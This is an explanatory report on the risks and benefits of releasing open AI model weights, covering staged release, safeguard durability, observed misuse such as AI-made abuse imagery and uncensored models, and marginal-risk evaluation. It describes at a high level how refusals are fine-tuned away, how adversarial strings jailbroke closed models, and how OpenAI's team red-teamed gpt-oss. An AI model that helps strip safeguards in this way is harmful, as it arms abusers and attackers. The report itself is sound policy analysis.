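They also describe two ideas that are more radical. A developer could train a model so that a dangerous capability is confined to one removable part, and publish the rest. Researchers have shown this only with small models. Alternatively, a developer could encrypt the weights so that they run only on chips with an authorised key. No one has demonstrated this for a frontier model. Whoever issued the keys would regain some of the control that open release gives away.

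### The stepwise release of GLM-5.3

Safeguards in the weights are fragile, which makes the time before publication valuable. A staged release, such as the recent one of GLM-5.3, is one way to use that time.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and withheld the weights. According to Axios, it had trained the model specifically to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model's ability to exploit flaws then grew faster than Z.ai had expected. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's own figures, which give the model a score of 54.4 on ExploitBench, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

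The release had three steps:

1. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit features for them, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests but allow defensive testing.
2. Z.ai widened access and offered the model through an API, so that it still controlled the service.
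3. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights on Hugging Face.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay before. His organisation later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so he may be inclined to judge the company favourably. The delay was still more than many developers of open-weight models have done. Z.ai acknowledged on the day of the announcement that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model after publication.

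The restrictions on GLM-5.3's exploit features ended when Z.ai released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts them with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for such work. Fasano and colleagues write that trusted defenders with access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and had about five months before comparable models became widely available. GLM-5.3's security partners had two weeks. eWeek reports that Z.ai's models found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but the company published that total on the first day of that period, so the delay can't account for it.

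Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a model close in capability to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to publish. Vonk reports that in Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts at known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. Anthropic published these results a month after the weights became public, when Z.ai could no longer act on them.

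Staged release helps most if findings from one stage can change what happens next. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and could consider outside studies of each size before releasing a larger one. Z.ai announced the length of its delay in advance, which left little time for partners to find a serious problem and for the company to correct it. A longer first stage might have allowed Anthropic and CAISI to finish their tests before publication. The framework that Z.ai later helped write goes further and recommends suspending a release if a model crosses certain red lines, such as a defined level of danger in cyberattacks or biology.

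### Tracing copies

After publication, people modify a model, rename it and upload the result under their own names. Model tracing is the attempt to identify which model such a copy came from, for example by comparing its weights with those of known models. A developer can also hide a mark in the weights that survives some modification, or train a model to leave a statistical pattern in its output.

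Someone who tries hard enough can defeat each of these methods. The UK AI Security Institute compares them to fingerprints, which are useful to the police even though a careful burglar wears gloves. If a version of GLM-5.3 without its refusals appeared on a download site under a new name, tracing might identify its origin and help the site find similar copies. Z.ai would also learn which of its safeguards people were removing. The institute thinks the main obstacle is getting download sites to adopt the methods.

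Tracing could also help to enforce licences. Tse and colleagues cite a finding by Xu and colleagues (2026) that ethical restrictions do not reliably carry over when people upload modified models. If a site could identify a model's ancestor, it could restore the missing terms. Another proposal is a searchable map of public models that records how they descend from one another.

Once weights are public, a developer can't monitor private copies of the model. It can look for abuse on its own hosted version and guess that similar abuse happens elsewhere, but it can't count those cases. Tracing can support an investigation after harm has come to light, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model.

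### What "durable" can mean

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A durable safeguard is therefore one that takes a lot of data, computing power, skill and time to remove. The limit is roughly the resources needed to train a comparable model without the safeguard, because an attacker who has those doesn't need the protected model.

By this measure, ordinary refusals are weak and most tamper-resistant training is only slightly better. Filtering from the start of pre-training is much stronger, at least for biology. It may still fall well short of the limit, because the model already has general intelligence and an attacker has to teach it only one subject.

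To be effective once weights are public, a safeguard has to be hard to remove even for the most capable person who might remove it and publish the result. Suppose removal costs $100,000, which deters 999 of every 1,000 people who would like to do it. If the remaining person uploads the altered weights, the other 999 can download them without having to remove the safeguard themselves.

The cost of removing a safeguard also falls over time. If the cost of training fell by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example, a safeguard that costs $1 million to remove today would cost about $110,000 to remove in two years. A useful claim about durability would therefore state which attacks the testers tried, how much they spent and when.

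How long a safeguard has to last depends on the danger. For software flaws, it may be enough to delay attackers until most users have installed the fixes. For a biological weapon against which no good defence exists, the safeguard has to last indefinitely, and one that holds for two years only postpones the problem.

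## What harm from freely available models has been observed

The ease of removing safeguards from an open-weight model shows only what people could do with it. Evidence of actual harm comes from child-protection organisations, security researchers and academics who search model-sharing sites. The evidence is strongest for sexual images and weaker for hacking and fraud. There is no publicly confirmed case in which an open-weight model helped someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

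### Sexual abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) calls open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate such material with AI, because they can run these models privately and without moderation. On some dark-web forums, offenders warn one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because the provider might keep records that identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services.

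People often adapt image models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. It takes only a few dozen pictures and an ordinary computer, and the add-on is easy to share. In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models on offer on one dark-web forum. Some produced likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors and young sports celebrities. The analysts have also found free add-ons that offenders trained on pictures of a woman the IWF calls Olivia, whose abuser recorded her when she was a small child. Offenders can still make new abuse images of her, although she is now in her twenties.

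The IWF counts the AI-made images and videos that its analysts judge to show child sexual abuse. The figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, and the latest figure comes from Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The number of still images in 2024 is the IWF's two-year total of 15,036 minus the other figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
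|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Not in this count |

The figure for the first half of 2026 is 40% higher than the 4,512 images that the IWF used as its total for all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images. The half-year figure is about 90% of the total for 2024, so if the second half of 2026 is similar, the annual number will have risen by about 80% in two years. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex, and the IWF reports that some images showed children under two.

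The number of still images fell in 2025, probably because offenders switched to video. IWF analysts noticed this shift but don't measure it, and developers released several open-source video models that year. The IWF says its totals also depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. AI-made material is still a small share of the abuse material it deals with.

The true number is probably higher than the IWF's count. Analysts sometimes recognise an image as artificial only because they know the victim and know the event never happened. They may therefore mistake some AI-made images of unknown children for photographs. Offenders also share material through encrypted networks that the IWF can't search.

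These totals include images from any AI tool, so they don't show what share came from open models. Evidence about that share comes mainly from analysts' observations of what offenders recommend and exchange. Casper and colleagues also describe altered open image models as the most common tools for making this material, but they rely partly on an earlier IWF report, so this isn't independent confirmation.

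Children are also reporting more faked images of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

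### Image models of real people

Adults face a similar problem. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models designed to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most of the models were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Of 2,000 models examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and nothing suggested that the women had consented.

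For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures and instead judged each model's purpose from its name, tags and description, many of which indicated sexual use. Their study is good evidence that the tools are widely available, but it doesn't measure how many sexual images people made with them.

Civitai banned models of real people in spring 2025. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the news site 404 Media cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

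*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied eight hosting sites and found 23,947 image models advertised for uses that at least one major site prohibits or restricts. This total counts every version and copy separately, and 38% of the models infringe intellectual property, for instance by imitating characters from games or cartoons. In the most serious categories, the researchers' AI classifier labelled 1,105 models as depicting minors in sexual contexts and 935 as imitating real people.

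About 12% of the models were still accessible after their original host had banned them, mostly because an archive site with no published content policy kept links to copies. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its content rules, a large batch of its models appeared on that archive.

The 935 imitations of real people are far fewer than the 35,000 that Hawkins and colleagues found a year earlier. Civitai's ban and the search method probably each explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues searched for keywords in model descriptions, but 80% of the Hugging Face repositories that store files for the archive have no description or an empty one. The search would miss any model stored only in a repository without a description.

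Wang and colleagues also tested 170 of the models. On prompts that matched a model's advertised use, an AI judge rated the pictures 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 3.07 for the general-purpose models that developers had built them from. The models therefore work roughly as advertised, though the general-purpose models scored nearly as high. One group of sellers with 668 models had completed 914 commissions, which is some evidence of paying customers.

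### Hacking and fraud

Security researchers have linked open-weight models to real attacks. Poireault (2026) reported in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models to orchestrate attacks on organisations in Asia. A month later, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that hacking groups with ties to the Chinese state had delegated mundane tasks to AI and used it to develop advanced malware. The number of attacks by these groups more than doubled after they began using AI in this way.

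In these cases, AI saved the attackers labour and helped them write code. AI may not have caused the doubling, since the groups may also have recruited people or chosen easier targets.

How the attackers ran the models also matters. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also offers a hosted service. An attacker who uses the service leaves records with the company and could have carried out the same attack if DeepSeek had never published the weights. Only an attacker who runs a private copy depends on the public weights. A report that hackers used DeepSeek is evidence that they misused an open-weight model, but not that its openness made the attack possible.

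Other evidence is weaker still. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration wrote in *Public Safety* that Meta's Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain other people's login details. According to De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, a product called Xanthorox AI, meant for hacking and for use on private machines, appeared on darknet forums in early 2025. But offering a product for sale doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack, and people who sell criminal tools have a reason to exaggerate what the tools can do.

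Laboratory results are separate from observed harm. De Gregorio also reports that DeepSeek R1 answered over 90% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, but the test didn't measure whether the model could break into anything. The cyber ranges and the Firefox experiment tested practical skill, but they too show only what an attacker could do.

Fraud is harder to trace to a particular model than hacking is, because a convincing email doesn't show which model wrote it. The number of scams in which criminals used an open-weight model is therefore very uncertain.

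### Biological and chemical weapons

The closest recent case involved a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. It emerged in September 2026 that someone had used Claude "in ways that could support" work on biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

In 2024, NTIA concluded that no model, open or closed, gave more help with biological or chemical weapons than sources already on the internet. That judgement is too old to apply to the models of late 2026. NTIA also noted that a person still needs laboratory equipment and practical skill to produce a pathogen or toxic chemical, an obstacle that better models don't remove by themselves.

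Users can quickly extend an open biological model. Less than a month after the release of Evo, an open model trained on DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans, though nobody has described this as misuse.

### Language models without refusals

The security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for language models that people had altered to stop refusing requests. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 12,360 repositories: 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, 8,164 compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware, 547 blends with other models, and 178 datasets for harmful training.

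Before November 2025, people published about 89 original altered models a month. Then a free tool made it possible to alter a model with a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. This is over three times the number of originals that 10a Labs later counted, probably because the earlier figure includes many repackaged copies that 10a Labs lists separately.

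Copies make the altered models hard to remove. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found. One of these accounts, which had 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but other accounts and sites may still offer the same models in different formats.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an altered model. It classified 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, including programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware. It called the other 1,232 ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group of applications, at 37%. A malicious program on GitHub is good evidence of its author's intentions, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it on a victim.

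### Why downloads do not measure harm

The altered models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* had an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Download counts don't measure how many people used the models or whether they intended to commit crimes. One person can download a model many times, and a company's servers may download it again whenever they restart. Downloads also varied widely between models, and the ten most popular had over 2.5 million each.

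Many people have harmless reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse requests. A crime novelist may need a violent scene, a security tester may need working attack code, and a researcher may want to compare a model with and without its safeguards. Others download a model out of curiosity and never use it.

Download counts can also understate harm. One person can download a model once, share it privately and make thousands of images with it. The 202 models on the forum that the IWF examined might have few recorded downloads, but they could cause far more harm than a popular chatbot that sometimes produces profanity. To measure harm, researchers need to count victims, abusive images, successful attacks or money lost, and then find out which model the offender used.

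### Who can see misuse

Monitoring also lets the developer of a closed model report misuse in detail. When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude, for example, it could state how many exchanges and fraudulent accounts were involved. Nobody has comparable records for private copies of an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues write that this makes it harder to study the risks of open-weight models, compare them with the benefits, and decide where to intervene.

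A list of publicly reported incidents tends to make closed models look more dangerous relative to open ones than they are. If Anthropic reports 20 cases of misuse and the publisher of an open-weight model reports none, the difference may only reflect how much misuse each company can see.

Offenders' choices probably increase the bias. The forum members who avoid hosted services do so because they fear detection, so people with the most to hide may be the most likely to use private models. But some criminals may accept the risk of detection to get a more capable closed model.

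The record for closed models is incomplete too. Their developers decide which cases to publish, and outsiders usually can't check the logs. Open models are easier to study in one respect, because researchers can search public sites for altered versions and the applications that use them. But NTIA notes that this works only if whoever altered the model uploads it publicly.

### What an absence of reports means

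Nobody knows what share of misuse cases become public and are traced to an open-weight model, but suppose, for illustration, that it is one in 100 for a certain kind of misuse. If 50 cases have occurred, the chance that none has led to a report is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 61%. With 300 cases, it is about 5%. At that rate, a lack of reports would be good evidence against hundreds of cases, but very weak evidence against dozens.

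Some kinds of harm are more likely to be noticed than others. A biological attack that killed many people would attract attention whatever tools the attacker had used. The lack of any known attack of this kind involving an open-weight model is therefore meaningful evidence that none has succeeded on a large scale. It is much weaker evidence that no one has tried and failed, or that no one is still asking a private model for advice.

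Fraud victims may notice that their money is gone, but they rarely learn which model wrote the message. The lack of reports naming open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that fraudsters don't use them. It also isn't evidence that they use them widely, so a claim that hidden misuse is large needs other evidence, such as seized computers or conversations between offenders.

Reports also take time, because investigators have to discover an attack, work out how it happened and decide what to publish. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public only since early November 2026, so even if attackers began using the model immediately, few cases would have become public by early December.

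## How much risk one release adds, and what it gives in return

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights must estimate the harm before anyone has misused the model. That estimate depends heavily on what the model is compared with. A model that can accurately describe a virus that might cause a pandemic looks dangerous compared with having no information at all, but it may add nothing to what people can already find with a library and a search engine. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

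In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step method based on how security specialists analyse threats to computer systems. They thought researchers disagreed about open models partly because studies covered different steps and made different assumptions.

### The six steps

The table applies the method to one threat, using open-weight models to find software flaws automatically. Kapoor and colleagues gave these answers in February 2024.

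| Step | Question | Answer for software flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search programs for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open-weight models? | Already serious, because one flaw can be enough and skilled attackers have long had automated search tools |
| 3. Existing defences | What limits the harm today? | Defenders run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and add layers of protection |
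| 4. Marginal risk | What do open-weight models add? | Little, with no known case of an attacker succeeding this way |
| 5. New defences | How easily can defenders respond? | Fairly easily, because language models also help to test programs and explain malware |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better tools and invest in them, and improved models don't change the balance much |

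For the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues also compared open models with closed ones. They showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently disclosed flaw, and both models found the flaw. A closed service can monitor such requests, but it can't easily tell an attacker from a programmer who wants to check the code. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low.

That conclusion is now out of date, and the method makes it easy to see which answers need revising. An attacker has since used DeepSeek's models to orchestrate attacks on organisations in Asia, and GLM-5.3 has turned public security fixes into working attacks on Firefox. These events change the answer to the fourth step and cast doubt on the assumption that better models would not change the balance. Defenders who can use the best closed models still have better tools, but their lead is only some months.

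For fake sexual images of real people, Kapoor and colleagues applied the same six steps and reached the opposite conclusion, judging the marginal risk of open models considerable. The problem existed before open image models, since people had long used Photoshop, and a bot on Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. But with open models, one person could fine-tune a model to depict a particular woman, and others could then use it without any skill. Because many image models run on a phone or laptop, the researchers thought it was too late to stop the spread of general-purpose models, but still feasible to act against versions made to produce these images.

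### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, one for each common type of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. The exception was a study of AI-made child sexual abuse material. Its researchers had measured how common such material already was on the forums they examined.

Most of the studies described the threat clearly. They were much weaker on the fourth step, where four of the seven gave no evidence of marginal risk at all:

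- A study of personalised scam emails didn't examine whether AI-written messages get past the filters in email services.
- A study of disinformation showed that models make text cheaper to produce, but not what it costs to distribute it through fake accounts, which is probably the larger expense.
- A study of biological weapons didn't compare a model's help with information on the web, or discuss controls on the purchase of materials.
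- Seger and colleagues, in their discussion of malware, didn't establish how common such attacks already were or compare open models with closed ones.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete study can still be right about the danger. They claim only that these studies don't demonstrate an increase in risk on their own. Nor are the gaps in the studies evidence that open models are safe. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so they may have found it natural to put the burden of proof on critics of openness.

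The method covers only deliberate misuse of kinds people have already thought of, and leaves out scenarios in which an AI system takes control. It also gives no way to weigh risks against benefits, so it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough published attempt by a developer to measure the risk a release adds. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the team tried to make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as dangerous as they could. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is a poor measure of what it can do once someone has removed the refusals.

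The team imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. It first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. It then trained one version further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in hacking. OpenAI did not publish either version.

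For comparison, the team chose three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger precautions. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

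| Biology test | What the model must do | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
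| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The model did best on written questions but remained well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access.

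The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The team tested it on five cyber ranges and on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately weak program to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed any of the ranges without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching code on a private machine might accept that many attempts, but making them on a live network would probably attract attention.

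### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that before the release, the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology or hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capability of open models. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High. The company also concluded that the release would not significantly advance open models' biological capability, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues write that their findings contributed to the decision to release the model, and that the release might add a small amount of biological capability.

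OpenAI had an obvious stake in this answer, but it invited outside criticism. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine of them. METR found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six urgent recommendations. However, METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

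METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI didn't disclose its thresholds for High capability in biology or explain how it had chosen them, though OpenAI said it had set them in advance. Without the thresholds, outsiders can check that gpt-oss scored lower than o3, but not how far either model was from the level that would have stopped the release.

OpenAI's study probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to existing open models, because the team fine-tuned only its own model. DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 might also have scored higher with the same fine-tuning. But the study may also underestimate how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because the team used fairly little training data and simple tools, and didn't try to restore the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out. METR points out that the study also didn't cover the possibility that a biology company with more resources than the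 imagined attacker might retrain the model heavily for its own research and publish the result.

These findings apply to August 2025. Open-weight models have since completed harder cyber ranges without help. In biology, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High a month before it released gpt-oss. Open models were less than a year behind closed ones, so an open-weight model of similar ability would probably follow soon. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High.

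### How small steps add up

OpenAI's question about advancing open models shows the main weakness of marginal risk. If developers compare each release with the previous one, they may approve every release and still reach a level of risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating.

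If ten releases each raise the risk of some harm by 5% over the level left by the previous one, the risk after the tenth is about 1.63 times the original (1.05^10). A rule that rejects any release adding more than 10% would allow all ten, but it would reject a single release that raised the risk by 63%, even though the final risk would be the same.

Imprecise tests make this worse. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their tests have margins of error several percentage points wide. If each model's increase in danger is smaller than the margin of error, ten developers in a row can honestly report that their model is not significantly more dangerous than the last.

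Someone who favours judging releases by their marginal risk can reply that the developer of the tenth model controls only the tenth increase in risk. If that developer holds back, the risk from the other nine releases remains, and the public gives up the new model's benefits to avoid a small increase. Defences may also improve between releases, in which case the increases don't simply multiply. The 2025 report also describes attention to marginal risk as important for keeping restrictions in proportion to the danger.

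The reply is sound for a single decision, but it fails as a general rule because every developer in the series can use it. A better rule is to decide first how much total risk is tolerable, then check whether each release would push the total past that fixed limit. If the limit in the example were 25% above the original level, the first four releases would pass, raising the risk by about 22%, but the fifth would fail because it would bring the increase to 28%.

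Wallace and colleagues accept much of this objection. They warn that a series of releases could bring open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump, and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute limit, provided that the company doesn't move it. Moonshot AI's promise not to extend the frontier of hacking ability sets no fixed limit. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not revise them for each new model. If new tests require a revision, it suggests announcing the changes before the evaluation begins.

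A baseline is harder to fix in practice than in the example. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Nobody can measure the risk of a biological attack to the nearest 5%, and people disagree about how much risk is tolerable. The limit also shouldn't stay fixed forever, since a society with better defences can safely tolerate more capable models, but any change needs a reason other than someone having just released a stronger model.

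### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues proposed a way to set such limits for open-weight models. Their framework considers four dimensions of risk:

- The deployment environment includes where people use the model, what it is connected to, and who supervises it.
- Threat sources include malicious users, and also human error and faults in the model itself.
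- Enabling capability is what the model can do that would make a particular harm possible.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm.

A model crosses the threshold when its capability, its likely users and its surroundings together create more risk than society can absorb. Developers have no formula for this and have to judge the four dimensions together. For example, a model might be acceptable only if companies that make DNA check every order for dangerous sequences.

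The result places the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even for copies that someone has stripped of safeguards or trained for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation and follows reports of problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take extra measures | Restricts or stages access, for example by admitting vetted researchers first or offering only an API |
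| Red | The model crosses a red line in a field such as biology or hacking | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Tse and colleagues set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. One reason is that a closed developer's filters, monitoring and bans reduce the risk. If these stopped nine out of ten attempts at misuse, publishing the weights would let ten times as many attempts succeed, even if the number of attackers stayed the same. Publication also gives the model to every kind of user, including teams able to remove its safeguards. So the developer must judge an open-weight model by the most a capable team could get it to do, whereas it can judge a closed one by how the whole service behaves.

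GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published before the framework appeared, would have trouble meeting the green zone's demanding condition, given what the model did to Firefox. Tse and colleagues still cite that release as an example of choosing access in steps. How strict the framework is in practice will depend on how developers apply the zones to their own models.

Tse and colleagues also recommend the most intensive checks for models more advanced than the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well behind them. As closed models improve, a model as dangerous as last year's best would therefore qualify for lighter checks. They do recognise that small increases in risk can accumulate, and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change.

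### What open weights give in return

#### Scrutiny and safety research

Open weights let outsiders look for flaws and check a developer's claims without asking permission. METR needed a confidentiality agreement to review the gpt-oss tests before release, but afterwards anyone could fine-tune the model and publish the results. This matters because some behaviours appear only after people modify a model or combine it with other software, sometimes many months after release.

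Developers can get some of this scrutiny without publishing the weights. Seger and colleagues suggest giving selected auditors full access, or paying the public to report safety problems. OpenAI tried a small programme of this kind for ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions, but said these revealed few problems its own testers had missed. If access is limited to selected auditors, the developer may choose friendly ones. Seger and colleagues therefore recommend that governments consider making audits compulsory for large and potentially dangerous models.

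Some safety research is impossible without a model's weights. Researchers need them to explain a model's behaviour by its internal workings. Researchers who want to repeat an old experiment need the same model, which a closed developer may have retired. Some studies also need the training data, such as those testing whether a model exaggerates the biases in that data.

In 2023, researchers used the weights of two open models to find a way to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. The developers of these models learned of a weakness in their safeguards, but attackers could read about it too.

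#### Privacy and local needs

A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send confidential records to another company. It can also use the model where the internet connection is poor. The smaller of OpenAI's gpt-oss models runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the larger one needs a single 80-gigabyte chip. On a test of realistic health conversations, the larger model scored nearly as well as o3. OpenAI argues that open models could be especially useful for health care in poorer countries, though it warns against using them for diagnosis or treatment.

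Anyone can also adapt an open-weight model to needs that its developer neglected. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss-120b answered 84.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly in French and 62.4% in Yoruba, a language of West Africa. A university in Nigeria could try to improve the model's Yoruba without waiting for OpenAI to do it.

#### Competition and power

A small company can build a product on an open-weight model without paying to train its own. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing time to train the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million in early 2024, and leading models now cost far more. But open weights don't change the fact that only a few companies supply the chips. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* identifies the overall effect on competition as a gap in the evidence. Companies may prefer a model because it works better, whether or not it is open.

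Open weights also spread the power to decide how AI behaves. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will discuss or refuse, and that decision becomes political once millions of people get information through the model. Users of an open-weight model can make different choices. This may be the most important benefit for people who distrust a few American and Chinese companies, or the governments that regulate them, and special access for auditors can't provide it.

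Kapoor and colleagues add that a variety of models makes society less vulnerable to a single fault. The Meltdown and Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, threatened a huge number of computers because so many relied on similar processors. Openness reduces this risk only if people use different models or change them substantially. If thousands of companies build on the same open model and leave it mostly unchanged, they share its flaws.

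#### Counting benefits the same way as risks

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, quotes Sam Altman's prediction that "far more good than bad will come from" the gpt-oss release. To test such a claim, a developer would have to measure benefits, like risks, by what the release adds to existing models. If other open models can already do nearly everything a new one can, the new one adds little danger but also little benefit. The case for gpt-oss therefore depends on what it did better than its rivals, such as running well on cheap hardware.

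Bengio and colleagues write that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the additional risk for models that are "not capable enough to be dangerous". Tse and colleagues cite this judgement without the condition, which makes it sound like a much broader endorsement. People disagree about whether the most capable models of late 2026 meet that condition.

### Do open weights help attackers or defenders more?

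Part of that disagreement concerns defence. If open weights help defenders more than attackers, publishing even a dangerous model could make society safer.

Seger and colleagues accept that openness has usually favoured defence in ordinary software, but in 2023 they expected the balance to shift towards attackers as AI models became more capable. Researchers don't understand well how these models work inside, so they may struggle to find the cause of a fault and may only partly fix it. For example, a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from malicious ones in a document it reads. Safety updates also often remove something the model could do before, which gives users a reason to keep the old version. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator, for example, may not want an update that blocks nudity.

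Seger and colleagues recommend that developers not openly release some highly capable models at first, but they leave open the possibility of release once society is better prepared. They call their conclusion tentative and say that the balance of risks and benefits will differ between models and uses.

The opposing view is that defenders need models they control. Tse and colleagues argue that a security team with open weights can adapt a model to its own systems, respond to an attack without waiting for a supplier, and avoid depending on a few closed providers. The US order that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos supports this argument, since such an order could not take away a model that a foreign hospital had already downloaded. Kapoor and colleagues add that defenders can gain more from automation than attackers can, because defenders have better access to their own systems.

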